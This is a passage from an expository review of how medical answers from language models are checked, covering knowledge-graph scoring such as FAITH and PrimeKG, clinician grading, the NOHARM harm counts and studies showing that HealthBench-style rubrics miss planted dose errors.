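1. GPT-4o reads the answer, lists the medical entities in it and writes each claim as a subject, a relation and an object. It repeats the search to find claims it missed, then re-examines its own list for invented ones.
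2. The program matches each name to a standard concept in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which links more than 200 medical vocabularies. The spellings "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis", for example, lead to the same concept. If a name has no match, the program labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it out.
3. It finds the shortest path in the graph between the subject and the object.
4. It gives the path a score.
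5. It averages the scores of all the claims in the answer.

UMLS also serves as the graph. The version that Zhou and colleagues used has more than 23 million relations among 3.4 million concepts.

For a path p and a claim t, the score is:

W(p, t) = S(p, t) × [ Σ e^(α·PR(eᵢ)) / u(rᵢ₋₁, r̂) + 1 / u(rₖ₋₁, r̂) ]⁻¹

The path has k entities, e₁ to eₖ, joined by k − 1 relations, r₁ to rₖ₋₁. The claim's own relation is r̂. The sum covers only the intermediate entities, e₂ to eₖ₋₁.

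- **S(p, t)** measures how close the path's relations are in meaning to the claim's relation. The program converts the name of each relation into a list of numbers, compares it with the list for r̂ using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions), and takes the average.
- **PR(eᵢ)** is the PageRank of an entity along the way, a measure of how well connected it is. A path through a very general entity, such as "disease", is weak evidence because almost everything connects to it. The constant α, which Zhou and colleagues set to 100, controls how much this lowers the score.
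- **u(rᵢ, r̂)** measures how closely the graph associates two types of relation. A higher value raises the score.

Scores range from −1 to 1. If the graph links the two entities directly, the sum is empty and the score is S × u. Since that score cannot exceed 1 when S is 1, u cannot exceed 1.

### The path from fluoxetine to flecainide

One example is the claim that fluoxetine raises flecainide levels. Its path in the graph has an "inhibits" edge from fluoxetine to CYP2D6 and a "metabolises" edge from CYP2D6 to flecainide. All the numbers that follow are invented.

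Suppose that "raises the level of" has a similarity of 0.5 to "inhibits" and 0.3 to "metabolises", so S is 0.4. CYP2D6 has a PageRank of 0.002, which makes the exponential term e^0.2, or 1.22. The two values of u are 0.8 and 0.5. Then:

W = 0.4 / (1.22 / 0.8 + 1 / 0.5) = 0.4 / 3.53 ≈ 0.11

This true claim scores low because a path with one entity in the middle puts at least 2 in the formula's denominator, which limits the score to 0.5. A claim that the graph records directly can score up to 1. The score therefore partly reflects how the graph's editors divided up their facts, and a correct explanation of an interaction may look more doubtful than a simple statement of what a drug treats.

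Small changes to the example reveal some other properties:

| Claim or change | S | Denominator | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoxetine raises flecainide levels | 0.40 | 3.53 | 0.11 |
| Fluoxetine lowers flecainide levels | 0.50 | 3.53 | 0.14 |
| Flecainide raises fluoxetine levels | 0.40 | 3.69 | 0.11 |
| First claim, but with a middle entity whose PageRank is 0.02 | 0.40 | 11.24 | 0.04 |

The second claim is false but scores highest, because "lowers" is closer in meaning to "inhibits" than "raises" is. Two negative-sounding steps can produce a positive effect, and an average of word similarities cannot represent this. The third claim reverses the two drugs. If the graph stores its links in both directions, the program finds the same path and gives almost the same score. PageRank works as intended in the last row, where a more connected middle entity cuts the score by about two thirds.

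### Agreement with clinicians

Zhou and colleagues recruited 20 UK clinicians with at least five years of practice. Each clinician rated five answers drawn at random from a pool covering 16 questions. The answers came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 or the official key, and at least two clinicians rated each one (kappa 0.64).

FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the clinicians' ratings, which means they account for about half of the variation in the ratings (0.70² = 0.49). BLEU, an older measure that counts the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, had a correlation of 0.08. The sample was small, with three answers to each of 16 questions. For these 48 answers, the 95% confidence interval for FAITH's correlation would be roughly 0.5 to 0.8. Part of the correlation may also come from the official answers, which the clinicians rated highest, because a score could correlate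 fairly well with the ratings just by separating these from the models' answers.

The clinicians then marked the most incorrect claim in each answer that they had rated below 5 out of 5 for factuality. FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59, so it missed about four in ten. In 83.6% of cases, the marked claim was among the five that FAITH scored lowest. That result is less meaningful for shorter answers, because five claims chosen at random from an answer with ten would include the marked claim half the time.

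Other tests support the general approach. Zhou and colleagues found that withholding the GPT-4o answers with the lowest FAITH scores on *MedQA* raised accuracy on the rest more than withholding those with the highest model uncertainty. FAITH scores had a correlation of 0.61 with expert judgements on 345 summaries of clinical trials. Rewording an answer ten times while keeping its medical content barely changed its score.

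To test how much the method depends on the graph, Zhou and colleagues deleted 20% of the links in UMLS, deleted 20% of its entities, or added 20% more links at random. They report worse performance after deleting entities or adding false links, but do not mention a loss from deleting links. A likely reason is that a dense graph offers other routes when a link is missing, whereas a false link can create a new shortest path. Wrong entries may therefore do more harm than missing ones, at least for an average score.

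All of this evidence concerns factual accuracy. Zhou and colleagues left out clinical decisions because these also require reasoning, which would have made factual accuracy harder to isolate. A high FAITH score is therefore only weak evidence that a drug the model recommends suits the patient. Nearly half of the most frequent errors FAITH found in GPT-4o's answers concerned features of diseases, such as symptoms, so the results may not carry over to drugs.

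### Dropped claims, averages and omissions

A FAITH score covers only the claims that the program can match to the knowledge graph. In the answer about the woman with atrial fibrillation, "50 mg every 12 hours" is a schedule, not a medical concept, so the score would probably leave out the dose. In that case, the score would be the same if the model had written 100 mg. The score might also leave out the advice to wait and take a beta blocker in the meantime.

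Averaging hides errors even when every claim has a match. An answer with nine claims that score 0.9 and one dangerous claim that scores −0.9 has an average of (9 × 0.9 − 0.9) / 10 = 0.72. An answer with ten claims that each score 0.7 would rank lower, although nothing in it conflicts with the graph. A model could also raise its average by adding true but trivial claims.

FAITH keeps the score for each claim, so a tester can show the lowest scores alongside the average. The comparison with clinicians supports doing this, because the worst claim was usually among the five lowest-scoring but often went unidentified. A tester can also report the share of claims with no match. In the checks of answers about clinical trials, the CHECK system had a separate verdict for such gaps, and a graph check could use the same one. Zhou and colleagues suggest combining several graphs to leave fewer claims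 unmatched, but they did not test this.

The remaining problem is information that the model never wrote. Xiang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLLMed*, look for omissions by comparing the model's reasoning with a reference path. Their system asks GPT-5-mini to diagnose a patient and give its reasoning as a chain of medical concepts. It then finds the shortest paths in a graph called iBKH from the facts in the question to the correct diagnosis, and a language model removes paths that are irrelevant to the case. Comparing the two reveals three types of error:

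- A missing error is a concept in the reference path that the model left out, and that leads to the correct diagnosis but not to the model's.
- A relation error is a step between two concepts that no path in the graph connects.
- A branch error is a step from a concept that can lead to the correct diagnosis to one that cannot.

By this definition, only a wrong diagnosis can have a missing error, because when the model's diagnosis is correct, any concept that leads to the correct diagnosis also leads to the model's. A model that did not use the decisive symptom but still gave the correct diagnosis would have no missing errors. Xiang and colleagues built the system to help developers find patterns across many cases. They tested it on 530 questions about diseases and symptoms, so its accuracy on drug recommendations is unknown.

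### Combining a graph with retrieved text

*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) supplements a text check with a knowledge graph. The program splits an answer into claims and estimates the probability that the retrieved passages support each one. It also looks up each claim's two entities in the graph and calculates how plausible the relation between them is.

One of their examples is the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved text did not mention Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness linked to aspirin in such children, and the text check gave the claim a 0.93 probability of support. The graph score was only 0.05. The program combines the two probabilities by taking a weighted average of their log-odds. This gave a combined probability of 0.18, so the program correctly rejected the claim. These figures imply that the graph score had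 about three quarters of the weight.

Ji and colleagues compared two graphs, DRKG and BioPortal. DRKG, built to find new uses for existing drugs, has about 97,000 entities and 5.8 million links. BioPortal combines many medical vocabularies and classifications. DRKG covered 62.7% of the pairs of entities in the claims, and BioPortal covered 94.2%.

The program could use DRKG to assess both entities together in 62.7% of the claims. This does not mean that DRKG confirmed those claims, or that the rest were false. Coverage of single names was higher, averaging 86% across the same answers, but checking a claim requires both of its entities. Even a graph that covers both may lack the relevant relation. For example, it could include flecainide and heart block without recording that heart block rules out flecainide.

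Coverage matters because a true claim can get a low score, which looks like a contradiction, if the graph has little information about it. DRKG's scores come from a model that estimates how well a pair fits the pattern of known links. Combining a low estimate with the text score can make the program more likely to reject a true claim. To prevent this, Ji and colleagues set the program to use the graph only if the text score is above 0.7 and the graph score is below 0.3, and otherwise to rely on the text alone. Both conditions were met for 12.3% of the claims linked to a graph.

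According to the main results, DRKG raised the share of claims judged contradicted from 29.2% to 34.2%, and BioPortal lowered it to 25.2%. Ji and colleagues attribute the 9-point difference to coverage. Their detailed results for the three models that wrote the answers give a different picture:

| Evidence | Med-Qwen2 | Med42 | Meditron3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 20.7% | 24.3% | 14.6% | 19.9% |
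| Text and DRKG | 10.4% | 25.7% | 27.3% | 21.1% |
| Text and BioPortal, no gate | 20.8% | 24.8% | 15.7% | 20.4% |
| Text and BioPortal, gate | 9.1% | 22.4% | 13.5% | 15.0% |

These averages do not match the main results, and DRKG's effect ranges from halving the rate to nearly doubling it. The comparison behind the 9-point difference also used the gate for BioPortal but not for DRKG. Without the gate, the two graphs differ by less than a point on average, so the table is weak evidence that coverage explains the gap.

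It is also unclear how the gate could have lowered these rates. It opens only when the graph score is lower than the text score, so it can reduce a claim's support but never increase it. The drop in contradictions must therefore come from another part of the program, perhaps how it rescales scores before choosing a verdict. A lower rate is an improvement only if the program was wrong to reject those claims.

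Human verdicts are better evidence. Ji and colleagues report that where the combined check and the text check differed, annotators agreed with the combined check on 69.8% of claims and with the text check on 63.4%. An annotator can agree with only one of two conflicting verdicts, so these figures should not total more than 100%, but they total 133%. They probably describe a wider set of claims.

Where the graph and text checks gave different verdicts, the graph corrected the text check on 72% of 47 claims about side effects and 68% of 63 claims about treating diseases with drugs. It made the verdict worse on 23% of 58 claims about lifestyle and general guidelines, because it found irrelevant connections. The samples are small, but they suggest that graph evidence is most useful for the drug claims that matter here.

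### A missing link is not evidence of falsehood

A missing link in a graph, like a missing entry in an interaction database, may mean only that nobody has recorded the relation. VeriLLMed treats an unreachable pair as an error, so it would penalize the model for a correct step that iBKH does not cover.

Language models make the same mistake when they search a graph themselves. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with PrimeKG, a large graph of drugs, genes and diseases. It used balanced sets of 100 questions about whether two entities were connected, and let a model search the graph one step at a time. For direct links, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and false items) was 92% to 98%. It fell to 67% when the connection ran from a drug through a protein to a disease.

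The model confirmed only 34% of the true two-step connections. Since its accuracies on true and false connections average 67%, it must have rejected nearly all the false ones. Du and colleagues found that it often treated a failed search as evidence that no relation existed. A clinician using such a system would get few false warnings about two-step mechanisms, but would not hear about most of the real ones.

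Supplying part of the graph in advance caused the opposite problem. The supplied part contained the necessary path for every true two-step item, but the model answered "yes" to 82% of all items and correctly rejected only 8% of the false ones. Du and colleagues conclude that a program should check the model's answer against an explicit path, because a model given graph text does not necessarily use it.

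### Paths that exist for the wrong reasons

One of the true items in that test connected lutein, a plant pigment, to stomach tumours through ALB, the gene for the blood protein albumin. The path is real, but it isn't evidence that lutein treats or causes stomach tumours. Such paths can be used to test whether two things are connected, but anyone checking a treatment claim also has to consider what each link means.

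Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025), in *From Knowledge Generation to Knowledge Verification*, used an even looser check. They had ChatGPT generate disease-drug pairs and counted a pair as verified if at least one research abstract mentioned both. About 90% passed when they searched abstracts from 2020 to 2024. The generated pairs included breast cancer with carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, and asthma with zidovudine, an HIV drug. An abstract can mention a drug and a disease because the drug failed, caused the disease or was given for something else, so the 90% doesn't measure how many pairs are correct treatments. Hamed and colleagues usefully point out that a pair without a match is unverified, not necessarily wrong.

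Direction is another common problem. The *TxAgent* paper gives two opposite accounts of the interaction between fluoxetine and mavorixafor, and a check that only looks for a path between the drugs would accept both. The graph itself may not preserve direction. *Combining LLMs and Knowledge Graphs to Reduce Hallucinations in Question Answering* (2024) had to change PrimeKG so that only links between entities of the same kind, such as two diseases, ran both ways, partly to make sentences generated from the graph more logical.

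Explicit rules can handle direction better than a similarity score. *MedRule-KG* (Su, 2026) gives a language model a few relevant triples and then checks its answer against fixed rules. One rule marks drugs A and B as incompatible if A inhibits an enzyme that metabolises B. When A is fluoxetine, B is flecainide and the enzyme is CYP2D6, the rule identifies the woman's interaction and fluoxetine as its cause.

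On 90 tasks about drug pairs, a model reasoning without the graph answered 76.7% correctly. Adding the triples raised this to 90%, and adding the rule check raised it to 100%. The checker enforced the same rules that defined the correct answers, so the perfect score is less informative than it looks. The rise to 90% is better evidence that the triples help, though the model still sometimes failed to apply facts it had just received.

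The rule is also too crude for prescribing. It would classify fluoxetine and flecainide as incompatible, whereas the fluoxetine label advises caution and a low starting dose. It doesn't account for how strongly one drug inhibits the enzyme or how much the other depends on it. Su's wider system allows partial penalties for some conflicts, but the triples still lack the numbers a doctor needs to choose a dose.

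Triples also omit exceptions and patient groups. The triple (flecainide, contraindicated in, heart block) leaves out the exception for patients with a pacemaker, so a program that relies on it could reject a correct recommendation for such a patient. The triple that links flecainide to atrial fibrillation leaves out the condition that the heart must be structurally normal.

### How PrimeKG's developers built it

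Developers of large graphs usually download existing databases, match different names for the same thing, and merge the results. Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023), in *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, combined 20 sources this way to make PrimeKG, which has 17,080 diseases and 4,050,249 relations. The sources include DrugBank for drugs and SIDER for side effects, according to *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, a study that used the graph to look for Alzheimer's treatments.

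Merging disease terms requires judging which ones are equivalent. *Comic*, a paper on finding new uses for drugs, explains that PrimeKG's developers reduced 22,236 disease terms to 17,080. PrimeKG still covers many more diseases than DRKG, which has 5,103, or the older graph Hetionet, which has 137. A check based on Hetionet would leave most claims about uncommon diseases unverified.

PrimeKG takes its links between drugs and diseases from a single database, DrugCentral. Rayeed and colleagues counted 9,388 indications, 30,675 contraindications and 2,568 off-label uses. PrimeKG's separate category for off-label uses is an advantage over a drug label because a program can recognise a common unapproved treatment without mistaking it for an approved one.

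### Errors in drug-disease links

Rayeed and colleagues compared some of these links with FDA labels for 472 drugs, using three indications and three contraindications for each drug. The full labels included 23.7% of the indications and 22.9% of the contraindications. The Contraindications sections included only 2.6% of the contraindications.

Most of the unmatched links could still be correct. PrimeKG often records a narrow subtype, such as adult-onset myasthenia gravis, where a label lists only myasthenia gravis, so a program that accepts only exact names will miss the match. Rayeed and colleagues propose using a classification of diseases to connect subtypes with their parent conditions, but they did not test whether this would resolve the unmatched cases correctly. Accepting every parent condition would cause new errors, because a warning about one type of diabetes may not apply to another.

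Differences in wording explain only a few of the cases where the program could not find a contraindication in the label's Contraindications section. Four annotators read 50 contraindications that the program could not find there and reached a majority verdict on 49. They judged that the condition was absent from the section in 45 cases and expressed in other words in three. Some of the absent conditions may appear elsewhere in the label.

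PrimeKG's contraindications can also be stronger than the warnings in written sources. Rayeed and colleagues matched PrimeKG's contraindications to sentences in Wikipedia, research abstracts and drug labels. Annotators classed 82 to 83% of the matched sentences as warnings or precautions and only 10 to 11% as formal prohibitions. A check against PrimeKG could therefore confirm a model's claim that a drug is contraindicated even if the written sources only advise caution. It could also reject a reasonable prescription because the graph lists a precaution as a contraindication.

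Du and colleagues checked for errors differently, by comparing PrimeKG with prescriptions from 183,950 hospital admissions. For each drug and condition, they calculated how much the odds of receiving the drug changed when the patient had the condition. If PrimeKG listed the drug as a treatment for the condition, the odds were typically about three times as high (a mean log odds ratio of 1.13). For pairs without a link in PrimeKG, the mean was 0.08, close to no difference. This is good evidence that PrimeKG's indications mostly reflect real treatment.

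The figure for contraindications was 0.12, about the same as for unlinked pairs, though it should have been negative if doctors avoided these drugs. Du and colleagues then split the patients into two halves and kept only the patterns that appeared in both. Doctors consistently avoided the drug in 649 of the listed contraindications and consistently prescribed it more often in 1,817.

Some of the 1,817 are clear errors. PrimeKG lists fondaparinux as contraindicated in heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a dangerous reaction to the blood thinner heparin, although fondaparinux is a standard treatment for it. *Combining LLMs and Knowledge Graphs to Reduce Hallucinations in Question Answering* contains another likely example. Its test questions, written for a reduced version of PrimeKG, include one about which drugs are contraindicated in dermatitis, with hydrocortisone listed as a correct answer.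 Doctors routinely treat most kinds of dermatitis with hydrocortisone cream.

Prescribing records are not always enough to tell whether a link is wrong. Doctors may give a drug despite a contraindication because the alternative is worse, and patients with a serious condition receive more drugs of every kind. A drug can also cause the condition that appears in the same record. The 1,817 links are therefore better treated as a list for experts to review than as a count of errors, but nobody has yet published such a review.

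The same uncertainty affects any warning system based on the graph. Du and colleagues found that in 29.9% of 28,582 intensive care stays, the patient received a drug that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated for an organ problem that appeared in the laboratory results but not in the coded diagnoses. Some of these patients may have been at risk, but others may have triggered the warning only because the contraindication link was wrong or too broad.

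A language model does little to filter out bad links in a knowledge graph. When Du and colleagues supplied links for a fact-checking task, the model followed links that prescribing contradicted about as readily as links that prescribing supported, with effects of 0.130 and 0.104 respectively. As with drug labels, a tester who grades answers against the same graph the model consulted will count errors copied from it as correct.

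### Joining the graph to the patient's record

Even a correct link between a drug and a condition applies only to patients who have that condition. Du and colleagues tested whether a model could tell if a condition in a person's record ruled out a particular drug. They used 70 questions based on the records of 39 people in an Alzheimer's research study and took the correct answers from PrimeKG.

Performance was measured as the probability that the model would score a real conflict higher than a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. The model reached 0.57 with the record alone, 0.55 with the graph alone, and 0.86 with both. Shuffling the graph's facts lowered the result to 0.53, so the improvement came from the specific links and not from having more text.

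For the woman on fluoxetine, the same approach would check flecainide's contraindications against her echocardiogram and medical history, and its interactions against her list of drugs. If her notes record a recent heart attack and the model still recommends the labelled starting dose, the check could catch the error, provided that the graph lists a recent heart attack as a contraindication to flecainide.

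Removing the decisive link from the graph produced a more worrying result. An earlier set of 114 questions included 57 with a real conflict, and the model reported having no supporting link for only nine of them. For the other 48, it cited another link in the material it had received. All of those links existed, so a check for made-up citations would have passed them.

An ordinary program may do this part of the job better than a language model. On the same 114 questions, looking up the answer directly in PrimeKG scored 0.96, while the model given both the record and the graph scored 0.86. The comparison favored the lookup, because PrimeKG also defined the correct answers and someone had already matched the patients' conditions to the graph. But when a claim depends on whether a particular link exists, a developer can have a program search for it and use the language model only to explain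 the result.

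## Grading by clinicians, scoring lists and other models

A clinician who reads a model's answer can judge whether the drug suits the patient, whether anything important is missing and how much harm a mistake could do. Drug labels, databases and knowledge graphs are little help with these questions. But clinicians' time is expensive, so researchers often have them write a scoring list once, then use a language model to apply it to thousands of answers. The grading model can check answers against the list about as reliably as doctors do, but it can still miss a dangerous dose if no item on the list mentions the dose.

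### Seven intensive care cases from 2023

In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, Chase, Most and colleagues (2025) had critical care clinicians write eight cases about patients with conditions such as sepsis and shock. One case served as an example for the models, which were tested on the other seven. In autumn 2023, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B each wrote a drug regimen for every test case. Seven critical care pharmacists then reviewed all 28 regimens without knowing which model had written each one.

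The pharmacists found a median of 4.1 to 6.9 medication errors per regimen, depending on the model. Most were less serious than overt errors. Across GPT-4's seven regimens, the pharmacists counted a median of 29 errors. About 19 were chances to improve the treatment, such as replacing a twice-daily drug with a once-daily one, and about seven were drugs the patient had no reason to take. Only one was an overt error, compared with four for Claude 2.

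Some mistakes were grave. For a patient with raised pressure in the skull, one model recommended 250 ml of highly concentrated saline, a treatment that doctors usually give in doses of 30 ml. Each pharmacist also recorded whether a regimen contained anything life-threatening:

| Model | Reviews reporting a life-threatening recommendation | Regimens with at least one such review | Most regimens on which all seven could have agreed |
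|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 of 49 (16.3%) | 3 of 7 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 14 of 49 (28.6%) | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19 of 49 (38.8%) | 7 of 7 | 2 |
| Claude 2 | 28 of 49 (57.1%) | 7 of 7 | 3 |

These percentages are shares of reviews, although the abstract presents them as shares of regimens. The last column follows from the other two. GPT-4's eight reports covered three regimens, so at most six of the seven pharmacists can have objected to any one regimen. The share of regimens counted as dangerous therefore depends heavily on whether one objection is enough or all seven pharmacists must agree.

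These results are now historical, because all four models are long out of date. The error counts also include only drugs that the pharmacists would have stopped, so they omit necessary drugs that a model failed to prescribe.

### How NOHARM counts harm and omissions

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a larger test that counts omissions, and updated it in 2026 with newer models such as GPT-5.5. Its 100 cases are based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, including drugs with doses, tests, referrals and advice to the patient. Physicians merged the duplicates into 4,249 options, and three physicians independently rated each option from 1 to 9:

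| Rating | What counts as an error | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the action out | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Leaving the action out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving the action out | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Neither | Uncertain | 1/3 |
| 3 | Recommending the action | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Recommending the action | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Recommending the action | Severe | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. An automated grader finds the actions in a model's answer and matches them to the options. Precision is the weighted share of the matched actions that the physicians considered appropriate, and recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the answer included. Wu and colleagues chose the weights because those weights produced a stable ranking of models, so the ratio of 24 to 1 does not estimate how much worse a severe error is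 for patients.

In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised her doctor to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. A check against drug labels might confirm each drug Gemini named, but the plan itself counted as an error under the physicians' ratings.

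The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so checking the claims in an answer would not have detected them.

An answer that recommended nothing would have had a severe error in only 37% of cases, because no single omission counted as severe in the other 63%. A model's rate of severe errors is therefore easier to judge against 37% than against 100%.

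The grader often marks an action as omitted when the answer implies it without stating it. Many of the omissions, counting all severities, concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The omission rates cover all kinds of action, so they are not error rates for drug recommendations alone.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 US generalist physicians wrote plans for the same cases. Physicians who could consult GPT-5.4 scored higher than those limited to conventional references, but lower than the leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations that the model had given them. The study used the same scoring list and grader for people and models, so any bias in the list towards answers as thorough as a model's would favour the models.

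### How far clinicians agree

The physicians who rated the NOHARM options agreed on 95.5% of those that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. Three ratings count as agreement if they lie within two points of each other, so ratings of 7, 8 and 9 agree even though they correspond to a mild, a moderate and a severe omission. The figure shows that physicians mostly agree on what to do, but it is weaker evidence that they agree on how much harm a mistake would cause.

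Agreement is lower when clinicians judge the consequences of a particular error. In *When Rubrics Fail*, described below, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 12 reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) whether errors planted in medical answers could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Two reviewers judged each of the 117 errors, and they agreed on 69%. Most of the disagreement concerned additions such as an invented citation for a correct fact. One reviewer thought the citation could not change the treatment, while another thought it could persuade a patient to consent.

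For nine types of error that made an answer directly wrong, such as a wrong dose, the reviewers agreed 84% of the time. Kappa was only 0.29 because they answered "yes" in 87% of these reviews, which makes chance agreement likely. The sample of 81 errors was too small to determine how much of the agreement was due to chance (95% confidence interval for kappa, −0.01 to 0.57). The clinicians who rated answers for the FAITH study reached a kappa of 0.64 on a more varied set.

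What raters know about an answer can also affect their verdicts. The reviewers in the planted-error study saw the altered passage highlighted, which made each error much easier to find than in practice. In the intensive care study, the pharmacists did not know which model had written a regimen, but models had written all of them. A rater who knows this may look harder for mistakes, and there is no way to tell whether regimens by doctors would have been rated higher. NOHARM largely avoids this problem because its physicians rated single actions instead of whole answers.

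### Scoring lists and the models that apply them

A scoring list, or rubric, sets out what a good answer to one question should contain. *HealthBench*, published by OpenAI in 2025, is the best-known example. According to Farrow and colleagues, 262 physicians contributed more than 5,000 health conversations and wrote a list for each. Every criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model decides, one criterion at a time, whether the answer meets it. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

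A hypothetical scoring list for the woman on fluoxetine might give 8 points for recommending an electrocardiogram before flecainide, 7 for mentioning the interaction and 5 for involving her cardiologist. An answer that did all three would earn all 20 points even if it also told her to take 100 mg of flecainide every 12 hours, because no criterion covers the dose.

About 86% of the criteria in *HealthBench* are specific to one question. The rest come from 34 general criteria that many questions share. *HealthBench Professional*, a later set of 525 tasks for clinicians, has far shorter lists, averaging about two criteria per task.

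Automated graders can be good at matching an answer to a list of actions. Wu and colleagues compared the NOHARM grader with three physicians on 1,410 decisions about whether an answer included an action. The grader's average kappa with the physicians was 0.80, slightly higher than the physicians' 0.78 with one another. Matching is a narrower task than finding everything wrong with an answer, so a high kappa does not show that the grader can detect errors that the list does not cover.

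### Planting errors to see whether the score falls

Farrow and colleagues tested this directly by planting one known error in each answer. The model o3 first answered questions from *HealthBench*, *HealthBench Professional* and *LiveMedBench*, a set based on real cases posted online. The study then went through four steps:

1. Two models checked which of 13 types of error could plausibly occur in each answer. A dose error, for example, needs an answer that mentions a dose.
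2. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, changed the answer to introduce one error and left the rest alone. It did not see the scoring list.
3. A program checked that the change was small enough. A further model checked that the error was of the right type, could affect the patient's care and read naturally.
4. The usual grader for each test scored the original and altered answers separately.

This produced 6,344 pairs of answers. If the scoring lists worked as a safety check, the original should have scored higher in nearly every pair. Ties were the most common result in all three tests:

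| Test | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

Detection depended greatly on the type of error. The first three columns of figures below show how often the original scored higher. The last shows how often the *HealthBench* list had no specific criterion that concerned the altered content:

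| Planted error | HealthBench | LiveMedBench | HealthBench Professional | No relevant criterion in HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 72.8% | 35.9% | 10.2% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 38.0% | 14.2% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 56.7% | 22.7% | 23.3% | 47% |
| Omission | 33.6% | 16.9% | 9.6% | 35% |
| Wrong dose, frequency or timing | 19.9% | 8.9% | 3.6% | 72% |
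| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 95% |
| Wrong threshold for acting | 15.8% | 11.5% | 5.8% | 88% |

Even the 19.9% for doses probably overstates detection. The altered answer scored higher in 11.6% of the same pairs, which suggests that some of the apparent detections were also chance. When Farrow and colleagues regraded all the *HealthBench* answers on another day, about 13% of pairs got a different result. Yet the clinicians who reviewed nine of the planted dose errors agreed that every one could change the patient's care.

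The errors were artificial, and nobody had confirmed that the original answers were free of mistakes. Real errors may come in groups or affect more of an answer, which could make them easier to detect. But a major advantage of the artificial design is that the two answers in a pair are nearly identical, so a tie can't be explained by better writing or fuller advice elsewhere.

### Why scoring lists miss wrong doses

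The last column of the table gives the main explanation. A physician writing a scoring list can foresee that an answer about chest pain should tell the patient to seek help, and an answer with too little urgency will fail that criterion. The physician will find it much harder to foresee which doses an answer will mention and how each might be wrong, and harder still to anticipate an invented study.

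A relevant criterion does not guarantee that an omission will be detected. Most of the planted omissions were covered by one, but only a third of them lowered the score. Simply making the list longer does not help either. Across *HealthBench* questions, longer lists produced fewer ties but also raised the share of decided pairs in which the altered answer won.

In a separate experiment, scoring lists were better at telling true answers from false ones when they contained specific facts. Farrow and colleagues took 490 pairs of true and false answers from *MedHallu*, a collection of medical questions, and scored them with different kinds of lists. They measured how often the true answer scored higher, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. On the hardest false answers, GPT-4.1 reached 0.64 with a general list that asked for accuracy and clarity, and 0.79 with lists of specific facts.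 Removing the facts from the specific lists lowered the result to 0.66. The model that wrote those lists had access to the research summary behind each true answer, which is more information than a list writer would usually have.

A better grader helps somewhat. On a similar set of *HealthBench* pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the original higher in 39.8% of cases and GPT-4.1 did so in 30.8%. On dose errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.63 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.56 on the same measure, where guessing gives 0.5. Different graders agreed much more often on specific criteria than on general ones, which depend more on the grader's own medical knowledge. Newer models may have more of that knowledge, but they can still only mark the criteria they are given.

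Given these results, a high score is reasonable evidence that an answer contains what the physicians asked for, but weak evidence that its doses are right. Two models with equal scores could differ considerably in how often they get a dose wrong.

### Ways to catch the missed errors

To catch more errors, Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each type, such as "recommends the wrong dosage, frequency, timing or schedule", and had GPT-4.1 apply the new criteria. It flagged 30.8% of the planted dose errors and 1.4% of the corresponding original answers. This was an improvement, but more than two thirds of the dose errors still passed.

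The same remedy seemed to work much better for invented evidence, and the grader detected 90.6% of it. The researchers then replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024. The grader labeled 29 of the 30 answers fabricated, often because it treated the publication dates as being in the future. It made the same mistake with eight of ten real studies from before 2024. The detection rate alone would have made the grader look excellent, even though it flagged nearly every added citation, real or invented.

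The other remedy is to check claims against outside sources, as the label checks do. The researchers chose 380 *HealthBench* pairs that had tied. GPT-4.1 then split each answer into claims, searched the web and judged whether the results supported them. It flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but also 55% of the corresponding passages in the original answers. For doses, it flagged 30 of the 36 planted errors and 20 of the 36 corresponding original passages.

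Some of those originals may have contained real mistakes, so 55% is not necessarily a false alarm rate. But a pharmacist who received these flags would also have to review more than half of the unaltered passages. Drug labels would be a better source for doses than general web pages, provided the program matched the dose to the right condition.

### A model and three pharmacists check the same answer

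Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026), in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, compared automated fact-checking with fact-checking by human experts. They invented a 23-year-old woman who takes isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, and thinks she may be pregnant. GPT-4o answered her question. GPT-4o, OpenBioLLM-70B (an open medical model) and three pharmacists working independently then checked the answer.

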